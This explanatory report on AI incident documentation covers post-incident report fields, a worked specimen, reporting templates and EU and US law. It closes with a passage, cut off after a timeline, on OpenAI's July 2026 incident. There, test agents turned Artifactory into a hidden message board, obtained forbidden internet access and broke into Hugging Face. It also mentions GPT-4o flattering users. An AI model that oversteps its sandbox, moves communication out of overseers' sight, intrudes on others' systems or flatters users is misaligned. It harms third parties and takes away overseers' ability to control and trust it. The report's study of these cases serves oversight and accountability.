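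A faulty model can also pass its faults on to later ones. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to the training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. One reward favoured responses with such creatures in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as the rest. The habit then spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI believes that training carried it over, and that using some of the models' responses as examples in later training reinforced it.

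OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins became less common in GPT-5.4. But the training of GPT-5.5 had begun before anyone found the cause, and its training examples contained many mentions of goblins. Employees noticed the habit immediately when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress it. The company also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Filtering was possible because "goblin" is easy to search for. Flattery and careless reasoning can't be found by keyword, so an operator can remove a faulty model's output from later training only if it has recorded which model wrote each example.

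When anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't enforce restrictions on copies that other people run, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework. The developer can take down the file, publish a corrected version and warn users, but each person with a copy decides whether to replace it.

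## What a post-incident report should contain

A team that has just rolled back a faulty version knows a lot about the failure but will forget much of it within months. The post-incident report records that knowledge for people who weren't there, such as engineers who later change the same component and customers who want to know whether they relied on a bad answer.

### The fields and their purpose

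A report should state the impact first, because readers use it to decide how much attention to pay. Every count needs a denominator, and the choice of denominator can make the same failure look trivial or serious. For its 2025 routing bug, Anthropic gave the share of requests affected, the share affected in the worst hour, and the share of Claude Code users affected, so readers could see how the fault grew and how many people it reached. OpenAI's detailed account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users gives no count of people or conversations affected.

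The report should give separate times for onset, detection, containment and recovery, because a delay at each stage suggests a different fix. A long gap between onset and detection calls for better monitoring. If the delay came between detection and containment, the staff on duty may have lacked the authority or the tools to act. A slow recovery may mean nobody had rehearsed a rollback.

The writer should also record how people found the failure and which earlier signals they missed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI, by its own account, missed or failed to act on before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Warnings look much clearer once everyone knows what followed, so it helps to add how many similar ones turned out to be nothing. If a team received 200 warnings and only three were real, better sorting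 would help more than telling staff to be vigilant.

A report should give the exact versions of the weights, prompt, harness and settings, so that another team can check whether it runs the same combination. It should also include examples of the behaviour, so that customers can search their own records for it. Anthropic, for instance, printed the Thai greeting that a user might have seen in the middle of an English answer. The examples should include ordinary cases as well as the worst one, with personal details removed.

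For each cause, the report should give the evidence and state how confident the investigators are. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had confirmed its compiler bug on Haiku 3.5 but only believed that the bug could have affected two other models. Otherwise, later readers will mistake guesses for findings. If an AI tool helped with the diagnosis, the report should also record the tool's diagnosis and whether it was correct. tianpan.co's *The postmortem template with no row for the model's inference* (2026) proposes a field for this, after an outage at the company Firetiger in which an AI agent had identified the problem but lacked the tools to roll back.

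The entries on containment and rollback should cover both the actions taken and their side effects, because a response can introduce new faults. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI incident documentation practice* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop in May, lists post-incident responses, data updates and retraining among the points where things can go wrong.

Investigators should list the evidence they had and the evidence they lacked. In their outside study of the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) acknowledge that their data missed a small fraction of the agents' activity. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Without such a list, a reader can't tell whether "we found no other cases" means that investigators searched complete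 records or had hardly any to search. Investigators should also list open questions and who is assigned to answer each, so that readers don't assume the inquiry settled everything.

Corrective actions need owners and dates, because people tend to neglect work that belongs to nobody. The owner is the person who will make the repair, who may not be the person who made the mistake, so naming an owner is consistent with Google's rule against blame. Neither Anthropic's 2025 report nor OpenAI's GPT-4o account gives owners or dates for the promised changes. A public version can leave out names, but dates would let customers check whether the company kept its promises.

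Corrections should also carry dates. OpenAI (2026) first described the Hugging Face incident on July 21 and later added three dated updates above the original text. In one, the company explained that the "pre-release model" in the first account was a research prototype it had never meant to release. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that changing the claims silently would have been the real failure, because a dated correction preserves what the organisation knew and why its account changed.

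### Changes for subtle failures

Five of these fields need different contents when the service kept running.

| Field | After an outage | After a subtle failure |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The time of the first errors | An estimate, with the evidence for it |
| Impact | A count of failed requests | A range based on a graded sample |
| Detection | The time of the first alert | The time somebody recognised the fault, and the dates of earlier complaints |
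| Examples | An error message | The question, the answer given and the right answer |
| Recovery | The time the error rate returned to normal | The time the system passed a test of its behaviour |

The failure began no later than the first bad answer on record and, if the investigators know which change caused it, no earlier than that change's release. The detection field should include complaints made before the investigation began, because a company that dates detection from the start of its investigation will appear to have reacted faster than it did. Anthropic's 2025 investigation, for example, began weeks after the first complaints.

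Health metrics can't show recovery from a subtle failure. To confirm recovery, the team needs to test the live system with questions that used to trigger the fault and compare its answers with a pass mark chosen in advance. Until the system passes, the accurate status is "contained" or "rolled back", not "resolved".

### A specimen report

Suppose an online shop has an AI support assistant that handles 200,000 conversations a day, 3% of them about refunds. Customers have 30 days to ask for a refund. An engineer shortens the system prompt, and the assistant starts telling some customers that they have 14 days. It still responds on time and with no technical errors. The shop's report might look like this.

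| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Impact | About 22,800 wrong answers (likely range 18,000 to 27,000): 20% of refund conversations, 0.6% of all conversations |
| Onset | September 1, 09:00, estimated from the release of prompt 87; the earliest wrong answer in the sample is from September 2 |
| Detection | September 18, 09:00 |
| Containment | September 20, 09:00: a fixed reply replaced the assistant's answers on refund periods |
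| Recovery | September 21, 16:00: no wrong answers to 300 refund questions on the live system |
| How found | A refunds clerk noticed that four customers had mentioned a 14-day limit |
| Signals missed | From September 4, more customers with refund questions asked for a human; on September 9, staff closed a complaint as a misunderstanding |
| Versions | Faulty: prompt 87. Restored: prompt 86. Model, harness and settings unchanged |
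| Example | The assistant told a customer who had bought boots three weeks earlier that the refund period was over; the customer had nine days left |
| Causes | Prompt 87 omitted the refund policy (high confidence: 62 of 300 test answers were wrong without the policy, none with it). The model filled the gap with a period common at other shops (low confidence) |
| Rollback | Prompt 86 restored on September 21 at 14:00; fixed reply removed before the test |
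| Evidence kept | 400 graded refund conversations, both prompts, the release log |
| Evidence missing | Conversations of the 8% of customers who turn off storage |
| Open questions | How many customers gave up a refund they were owed? Did prompt 87 cause wrong answers about warranties? |
| Corrective actions | Write to affected customers and accept late claims (head of customer service, October 2). Make the 300 questions a condition of every prompt release (assistant team lead, October 9). Grade 20 refund answers a day (quality manager, October 9) |
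| Corrections | October 5: onset moved from September 2 to September 1 after a check of the release log, which raised the estimate from 21,600 to 22,800 |

The assistant has 200,000 × 3% = 6,000 refund conversations a day. If it gets 20% of them wrong, it gives 1,200 wrong answers a day, or 22,800 over the 19 days from onset to containment. The 20% is itself an estimate, because reviewers found 80 wrong answers in a random sample of 400. The usual 95% range is

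0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.20 ± 0.04

or 16% to 24% of 114,000 refund conversations, which gives the range in the report. It covers only sampling error. A mistake of one day in the onset would move the total by another 1,200, and customers who turn off storage may ask different questions from everyone else. The number of people is also lower than the number of answers if some customers asked twice.

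Both percentages in the impact field are correct, but a manager who saw only the 0.6% might think the failure hardly worth a report, even though the risk to a customer with a refund question was one in five.

The four times show that the shop should focus on detecting faults sooner. The fault ran for 17 days before anybody recognised it, and the assistant gave about 20,400 wrong answers in that time. It gave another 2,400 in the two days between detection and containment, so a faster rollback would have prevented at most about a tenth of the wrong answers. If reviewers had graded 20 refund answers a day, they would have had a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) of finding a wrong one on the first full day. If they had drawn their 20 conversations from all topics, the chance would have been only 11% (1 − 0.994²⁰).

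Passing the recovery test doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If 1% of refund answers were still wrong, the system would have a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering all 300 questions without a mistake. The shop can reasonably claim that the rate is below 1%, which still allows up to 60 wrong answers a day.

### Published templates

Governments and researchers have proposed standard forms for AI incidents, mostly for collecting reports from many organisations. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They started with 88 criteria from four existing systems, including a database of product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 others. Seven of the 29 are mandatory: title, description, the AI system's relation to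 the incident, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists what mandatory reports should contain. The list draws on twelve AI databases and documents and on reporting systems in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. It includes near misses, because these can show what prevented the harm.

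| Information | OECD framework | CSET components |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | First known occurrence, optional | Start date, end date and duration |
| Detection | No field | No field |
| Scale | Number affected, optional | Estimate of everyone adversely affected |
| Version | Name and version, optional | System card, model card and datasheet |
| Response | Prevention, mitigation, ceasing or remediation, optional | "Mitigation, termination, etc." |
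| Version restored | No field | No field |
| Test of recovery | No field | No field |
| Confidence in the cause | No field | No field |

The shop could fill in all seven of the OECD's mandatory fields without saying when the fault began, how many customers it affected or whether it had ended. CSET's list would include the dates and scale, but a system or model card might be identical before and after September 1, because these cards describe a product in general and seldom change when a prompt is edited. Neither template would show that the shop had returned to prompt 86 or how it knew that this had worked.

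Both templates also define an incident by harm, such as injury, property damage or a violation of rights. The shop's case would probably count, because a customer who loses a refund is harmed financially. Many subtle failures would be harder to fit under this definition. For example, a programmer whose coding assistant got worse for a month has lost time, but few people would report that as harm to property.

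These omissions are partly deliberate. Perset and colleagues wanted a form that anyone could submit, and an outsider can't know a prompt's version number. They suggest that authorities may want more detail on causes and mitigations from organisations with privileged access, and they let countries make more fields mandatory. The OECD plans to use the form in its AI Incidents Monitor, which has relied on the news media. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) still analysed media reports, which would not include a refund error that no journalist noticed.

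The Coalition for Secure AI's industry guidance, *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), recommends rolling back to an earlier model, validating the repaired system before redeploying it, and holding a blameless review that assigns each action an owner and a deadline. It counts declining accuracy as a type of incident, but all six of its sample playbooks are about attacks, even though most reported incidents don't involve one. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% involved no attacker.

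An international standard for incident reports is also in preparation. *ISO/IEC 25870*, a set of slides from the US standards agency NIST, describes the standard's scope as the data elements for reporting AI system incidents. Work so far has included comparing reporting schemes for medical devices and consumer products, and laws such as the EU's AI Act. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) addresses the later decision of when a country should involve others in its response.

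The simplest way to improve the OECD and CSET forms would be to add five fields for organisations that run the failed system: how they detected the failure, which version failed, which version they restored, how they tested the recovery, and how confident they are about the cause. Outsiders could leave these fields blank.

### Internal and public versions

A company may need one report for its engineers and another for the public. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, engineers write the post-mortem and consult the legal and communications staff. Communications staff write statements to outsiders, legal staff are accountable for them, and engineers are only informed. A company that follows this division exactly could publish mistakes that its engineers would have caught. The public report can leave out customers' names and the details of internal machines, but it should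 give the same dates, scale and causes as the internal one.

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a short account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a technical report, so readers could compare them. Other developers may need a third version with technical details that a company would share only in confidence. In its slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats this kind of continuing exchange as separate from formal notices to a government.

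Lawyers often prefer that a company write less. RadarFirst's *Special Considerations* (2026), a paper from an incident-software vendor, warns that using general-purpose AI tools during a response may create prompts, chat histories and logs that the other side in a lawsuit could obtain. A candid report carries a similar risk. A sentence such as "We did not test refund answers before the release" helps the next engineer, but a customer's lawyer could also use it against the company.

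Writing a report carries legal risk, but complaints and release logs show the same facts even if nobody writes one. Writing nothing also lets the harm continue. If one in 20 of the shop's wrong answers cost a customer a $40 refund, customers lost about $46,000, which the shop owed them anyway. A sensible compromise is to limit the report to facts, causes and repairs, and put opinions about legal liability in a separate document for the lawyers.

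Security can justify delaying the release of some details. OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face incident did not name the outside software whose flaw its models had exploited to reach the internet. A week later the company identified it as Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and said that it had told the vendor about the flaw. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether trade secrets justify withholding information. Wijk and colleagues gave OpenAI more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning in a private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. They included marked paraphrases of some of the others and stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, so readers could at least see where information was missing.

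### Who should write the report

The operator's engineers know the system, have the logs and can start at once, so they will write most reports. They also have reasons to favour explanations that make the operator look careful. An outside investigator has fewer such reasons but depends on the operator for access to the system and its logs.

The two reports on the Hugging Face incident show how much a report depends on the terms under which it is written. OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside investigators' was 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research (both AI safety organisations), worked at OpenAI for six days in total.

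| Term | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI chose the dates; earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs were excluded |
| Data | More than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, after OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and supplied more |
| Redaction | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Money | No payment, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
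| Check on OpenAI's report | None; the investigators did not see it before publication |

Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they disclose that some of their drafting choices reflected a worry that companies might stop inviting outsiders in. On the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, one commenter called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive and wanted editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American transport accidents. The commenter suggested a law requiring both if companies refuse. Dixon and Frase had already proposed an agency modelled on the NTSB for significant AI incidents.

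The commenter is right that an investigation is only partly independent when the company being investigated sets the scope and can redact the findings. Even so, the outside investigators reported details from transcripts that the public could not have read. OpenAI's own report disclosed the missed warning signs that Axios described, although the investigators' scope excluded earlier incidents in training. A severe incident therefore warrants both kinds of report, and the outsiders should be free to examine the company's response. For a wrong refund period, the shop's own report is enough, as long as the shop keeps its graded sample so that someone else can check the figures.

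### Whether reports prevent repeats

Supporters of incident reporting expect it to prevent repeated failures. Perset and colleagues and Dixon and Frase give this as a reason for their templates, but don't test it in either document. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds the literature on AI governance generally supportive of reporting, but notes that proposals differ and even conflict in design and aims. Researchers' support is weaker evidence that reporting prevents repeated failures than a measured fall in those failures would be.

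Aviation is the usual model for incident reports. Commercial flying has become much safer over the decades in which official investigators have published accident reports, but it is hard to tell from that trend how much the reports contributed. Aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved, partly because of the reports' recommendations. Aviation regulators can also ground an aircraft or order a repair, whereas a company that publishes its own report on an AI failure may face no such pressure to make the fixes the report calls for.

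In 1986 NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger when a seal in a booster rocket joint failed. After the official inquiry, NASA redesigned the joint, and the new design never caused another accident. In 2003 NASA lost Columbia after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing. The investigating board concluded that NASA had not corrected the organisational failings behind the Challenger disaster. In both cases, managers had seen the fault on earlier flights and come to accept it. The first inquiry had helped to prevent a repeat of the technical fault, but not of the way NASA handled warnings. Google's repair to its disk-erasing software, which the company credits with making a later failure much smaller, was also technical.

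A single company would struggle to measure whether writing reports reduces repeated failures. Suppose it has ten repeated failures in the year before it starts writing reports and six in the year after. If nothing had changed, each of the 16 would be equally likely to fall in either year, and six or fewer would fall in the second year 23% of the time. If ten such companies pooled their figures and found a drop from 100 to 60, a drop at least that large would happen by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The companies would have to count repeats in the same way to pool their figures, which is a good reason to use a common form. The counts could also rise at first, because staff who are asked to report failures will notice more of them.

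An operator can still learn from its own cases by adding a field for earlier reports on the same cause. If the shop misstates its refund period again next year, that field should show whether the team finished the actions due in October. If the team finished them, the diagnosis was probably wrong or the test too narrow. Otherwise, the shop already had a remedy and needs to find out why nobody carried it out.

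## What the law requires to be logged and reported

Most of the records described so far are voluntary. The European Union, California and New York require some of them, mainly for severe harm and for a limited set of products and developers. The shop whose assistant misstated the refund period would not have to report the error under these AI laws.

### Logs for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires logging for high-risk systems. Some are products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products. Others have a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. The company that develops a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

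The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help providers monitor the system after it is sold, and help deployers monitor it in use. The article lists minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Those systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

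The provider of a hiring tool has to work out which events are relevant. A log of times and error codes would not show that a new prompt had changed how the tool ranks applicants, so it would do little to identify that risk. The draft European logging standard described earlier is meant to guide such choices.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and versions falls short of Article 12 when people and AI systems work together. It contends that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercises. For example, a log of model outputs would not show that a recruiter approved every rejection without reading it. That is a good reason to record what the reviewer saw and did, but Article 12 is worded too generally to settle whether the law requires it.

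Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Baig and Kazmi's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Six months would have covered every delayed discovery described in earlier sections, but the minimum applies only to what the system logs, which may not include its answers.

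### Serious incidents

A provider must report a serious incident involving a high-risk system to the authority in the member state where it occurred. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the duty and the guidance on it. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

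- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The definition leaves out near misses, because one of these outcomes must have happened.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately after establishing a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI system and the incident, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. If a provider learns of an injury on March 1 and finds a likely link on March 6, it must report on March 6 rather than wait until March 16. The 15-day limit shortens to ten days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must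 immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Bisection or ablation on the only copy of a faulty system could break this rule. The rule doesn't clearly forbid an urgent rollback, which may not count as an "investigation", but a careful provider would save the faulty version and its settings first and send a short initial report the same day.

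The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance by August 2, 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting template on September 26, 2025 (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that the draft counts serious psychological conditions as serious harm to health.

### The new European dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules before they took effect. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the rules on classification and logging to December 2, 2027, for the purposes in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for regulated products. No operator will therefore have to keep logs under Articles 12, 19 or 26 in December 2026.

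Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a different chapter of the Act, and the regulation left that chapter's start date at August 2, 2026. However, no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, so no incidents have to be reported under Article 73 before then. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, therefore gives the 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reports too.

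Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. A company that sells one unit of a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling identical units without the required logs. If it regularly replaces the model behind the tool, it will find it harder to claim that the design is the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

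The regulation also made the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, the exclusive supervisor of most AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model. The office receives the serious-incident reports for those systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It can also order the systems' operators to retain any data and documents it needs to check compliance, which could preserve the logs of a subtle failure that is still going on.

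### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2, 2026. The Omnibus left the duties in place, and the National Law Review warned companies not to mistake it for a broad pause in regulation.

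Companies can show that they comply with the law by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter, whose ninth commitment covers serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary (2025), companies must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases as well as their own records, and give users and downstream developers a way to report them. This could help companies find subtle failures, which outsiders often notice first.

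A company's report under the code must include the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, the corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The deadline depends on the harm. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for the other listed harms.

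The company sends updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, adds that companies must keep the documentation for at least five years and may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one.

The European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models on November 4, 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). act legal would have expected the template to include a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

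### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists four kinds of "critical safety incident": model tampering that causes serious harm, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes injury, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards.

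The statute defines these terms narrowly. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single event of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Evading safeguards counts only if the model deceived its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This is the only one of the four triggers that requires no harm, so developers must report some near misses in California that they would not have to report under Article 73.

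California's AI safety law requires a developer to report a qualifying incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to the statute's text on the legal research site Counsel Stack. A developer can comply without giving the root cause, the model version or the number of people affected. The attorney general can seek civil penalties, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains.

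The California Legislature exempted the reports from the state's public records law, so officials can learn from them, but other developers can't search them for faults they may share. Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the interval for these summaries as every three months.

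New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definitions but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

| Law | Who is covered | What triggers a report | Deadline | Required contents | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
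| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers, with supporting duties for deployers | One of the four serious outcomes | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | No list in Article 73; draft template | Logs for at least six months |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | The same outcomes, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the code | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Under the code: timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, model's role, corrective actions, root cause | Incident documentation for five years under the code |
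| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Harmful tampering, catastrophic harm, loss of control with injury, dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement, whether use was internal | No minimum for logs of use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Largely as in California | 72 hours | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement | No minimum for logs of use |

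### Two subtle failures under these rules

None of these laws required a report on GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 or on Anthropic's routing fault that August. The flattery came before any of the duties applied. The routing fault began three days after the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, but the Act gave models already on sale, including Sonnet 4, until August 2027 to comply. A fairer test is whether the laws would require reports if both failures happened again in January 2028 with new models that the laws cover.

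The routing fault would have to be reported if it involved a high-risk system and led to one of the four outcomes. A coding assistant normally isn't high-risk, but a hospital might use the same model in a tool that decides which emergency patients to see first, which is an Annex III purpose. Slower work and worse code are not among the four outcomes. It doesn't matter whether the fault affects 0.8% of requests or 16%, because the Act has no threshold for the number of bad answers. One bad answer is enough if the hospital's tool ranks a patient too low and the patient suffers serious harm.

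The third step is to find a likely causal link, which would require someone to match the bad answer with the model developer's routing logs. The developer may never hear about the patient unless the tool's provider uses the reporting channel that the code of practice calls for. The developer might also argue that the code concerns models, while this fault was in the routing software. The fault is not reportable in California or New York, because nobody tampered with the weights or lost control of the model, and the model deceived nobody.

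The flattering update is a closer case in Europe. A general chatbot isn't normally high-risk, so Article 73 would not apply, but the duty for general-purpose models could. The update alone would not trigger a report, however many people it affected. A hospitalisation or suicide probably would if the developer found a likely link to the model, since act legal's summary of the 15-day category includes mental as well as physical harm. That link would be hard to establish for the mental health crises The New York Times found, because the newspaper did not match them to versions of the model.

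SB 53 would still not apply. The newspaper found nearly 50 crises, which is close to California's threshold, but they did not come from a single event of a listed kind, and most were not deaths or hospitalisations. The model was under its developer's control, and it flattered its users rather than its developer. New York's law should give the same result. Both failures could therefore recur in 2028 without anyone having to report them, unless somebody suffered severe harm and an investigator could trace it to the fault.

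### Data protection and the 2025 preservation order

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company keep personal data only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. It also gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions for legal obligations and legal claims. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is such an obligation, so a user's request would not normally force a provider to delete a required log. But the minimum doesn't entitle the provider to keep every conversation for five years in case a fault turns up. An operator can much more easily justify keeping only the conversations connected with a known incident. It can usually write the incident documentation that the code requires without naming any users.

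A court can override a company's deletion schedule. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and the news organisations in the case wanted evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order covered consumer accounts and API customers without zero-retention terms, but not ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI objected that it would have to keep conversations that users had deleted.

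OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, after 136 days, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

The order shows that a company can stop deleting data when it has to, so technical difficulty is a weak excuse for losing the evidence of a known failure. But it came too late to recover chats that OpenAI had already erased, and it covered millions of people with no connection to the dispute. An early order for a random sample would have exposed far fewer of them, and a sample is nearly as good as the full set for estimating how often ChatGPT reproduces articles.

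The order may have accidentally preserved evidence of a subtle failure. If a user deleted a flattering conversation on April 26, 2025, OpenAI's 30-day limit would have expired on May 26, after the order took effect. But OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the preserved data, and only to meet its legal obligations, so engineers studying the flattery could not simply have used it. An operator that wants logs for investigating failures needs to establish that purpose, and its limits, in advance, because records preserved for another purpose may not be available.

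### The Medicare portal

OpenAI accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026. It discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the access occurred. The case came before a parliamentary hearing on October 6.

Between 44 and 74 days passed before the discovery, depending on which day in August it was made, and another 10 to 40 days passed before the notice. The second delay can be compared with the deadlines in the table above, if each deadline is counted from the discovery.

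| Deadline | Last day if discovered on August 1 | Last day if discovered on August 31 | Would September 10 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | August 4 | September 3 | No |
| 5 days (EU code, cybersecurity breach) | August 6 | September 5 | No |
| 15 days (California) | August 16 | September 15 | Only if discovered on or after August 26 |

This comparison is only about speed and doesn't show that OpenAI broke any of these rules. New York's law was not yet in force. California's law would apply only if the access caused injury or catastrophic harm, or involved dangerous deception of OpenAI, and the EU's code would apply only if the breach was serious. More importantly, none of these rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The reports go to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and the owner of the affected computers might never see them.

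Australia's privacy law requires an organisation that holds personal information to notify the regulator and the people affected if unauthorised access is likely to cause serious harm. The organisation has 30 days to assess a suspected breach. This leaves a gap when an AI company accesses another organisation's system, because that organisation can't begin its assessment until it notices the access or the company reports it.

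A duty to notify the owner of an affected system within a few days of discovery would close this gap. Companies often don't know at first what an agent did or whose system it reached, and a hasty warning may be wrong. Allowing an incomplete first report, as the EU does, would solve most of this problem, because the owner can start checking its own logs while the company continues its investigation. If the owner of a portal deletes its logs after 90 days, a notice on the 84th day leaves it six days to save the relevant entries.

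## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI did not stop the tests until July 19, almost eight weeks after some of its employees first saw agents sending each other unauthorised messages. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long reports on August 26, so the public can follow the case from the first signal to publication.

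### From the first message to the disclosure

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes that mostly keep them apart from each other and often from the internet. The company gave the agents a shared login to Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, so they could install software. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that couldn't reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory on May 12 asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and Artifactory became an unofficial message board.

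| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool detects scanning of OpenAI's internal network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4 | The agents' heavy use makes Artifactory unavailable |
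| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident and takes Artifactory offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the intrusion |
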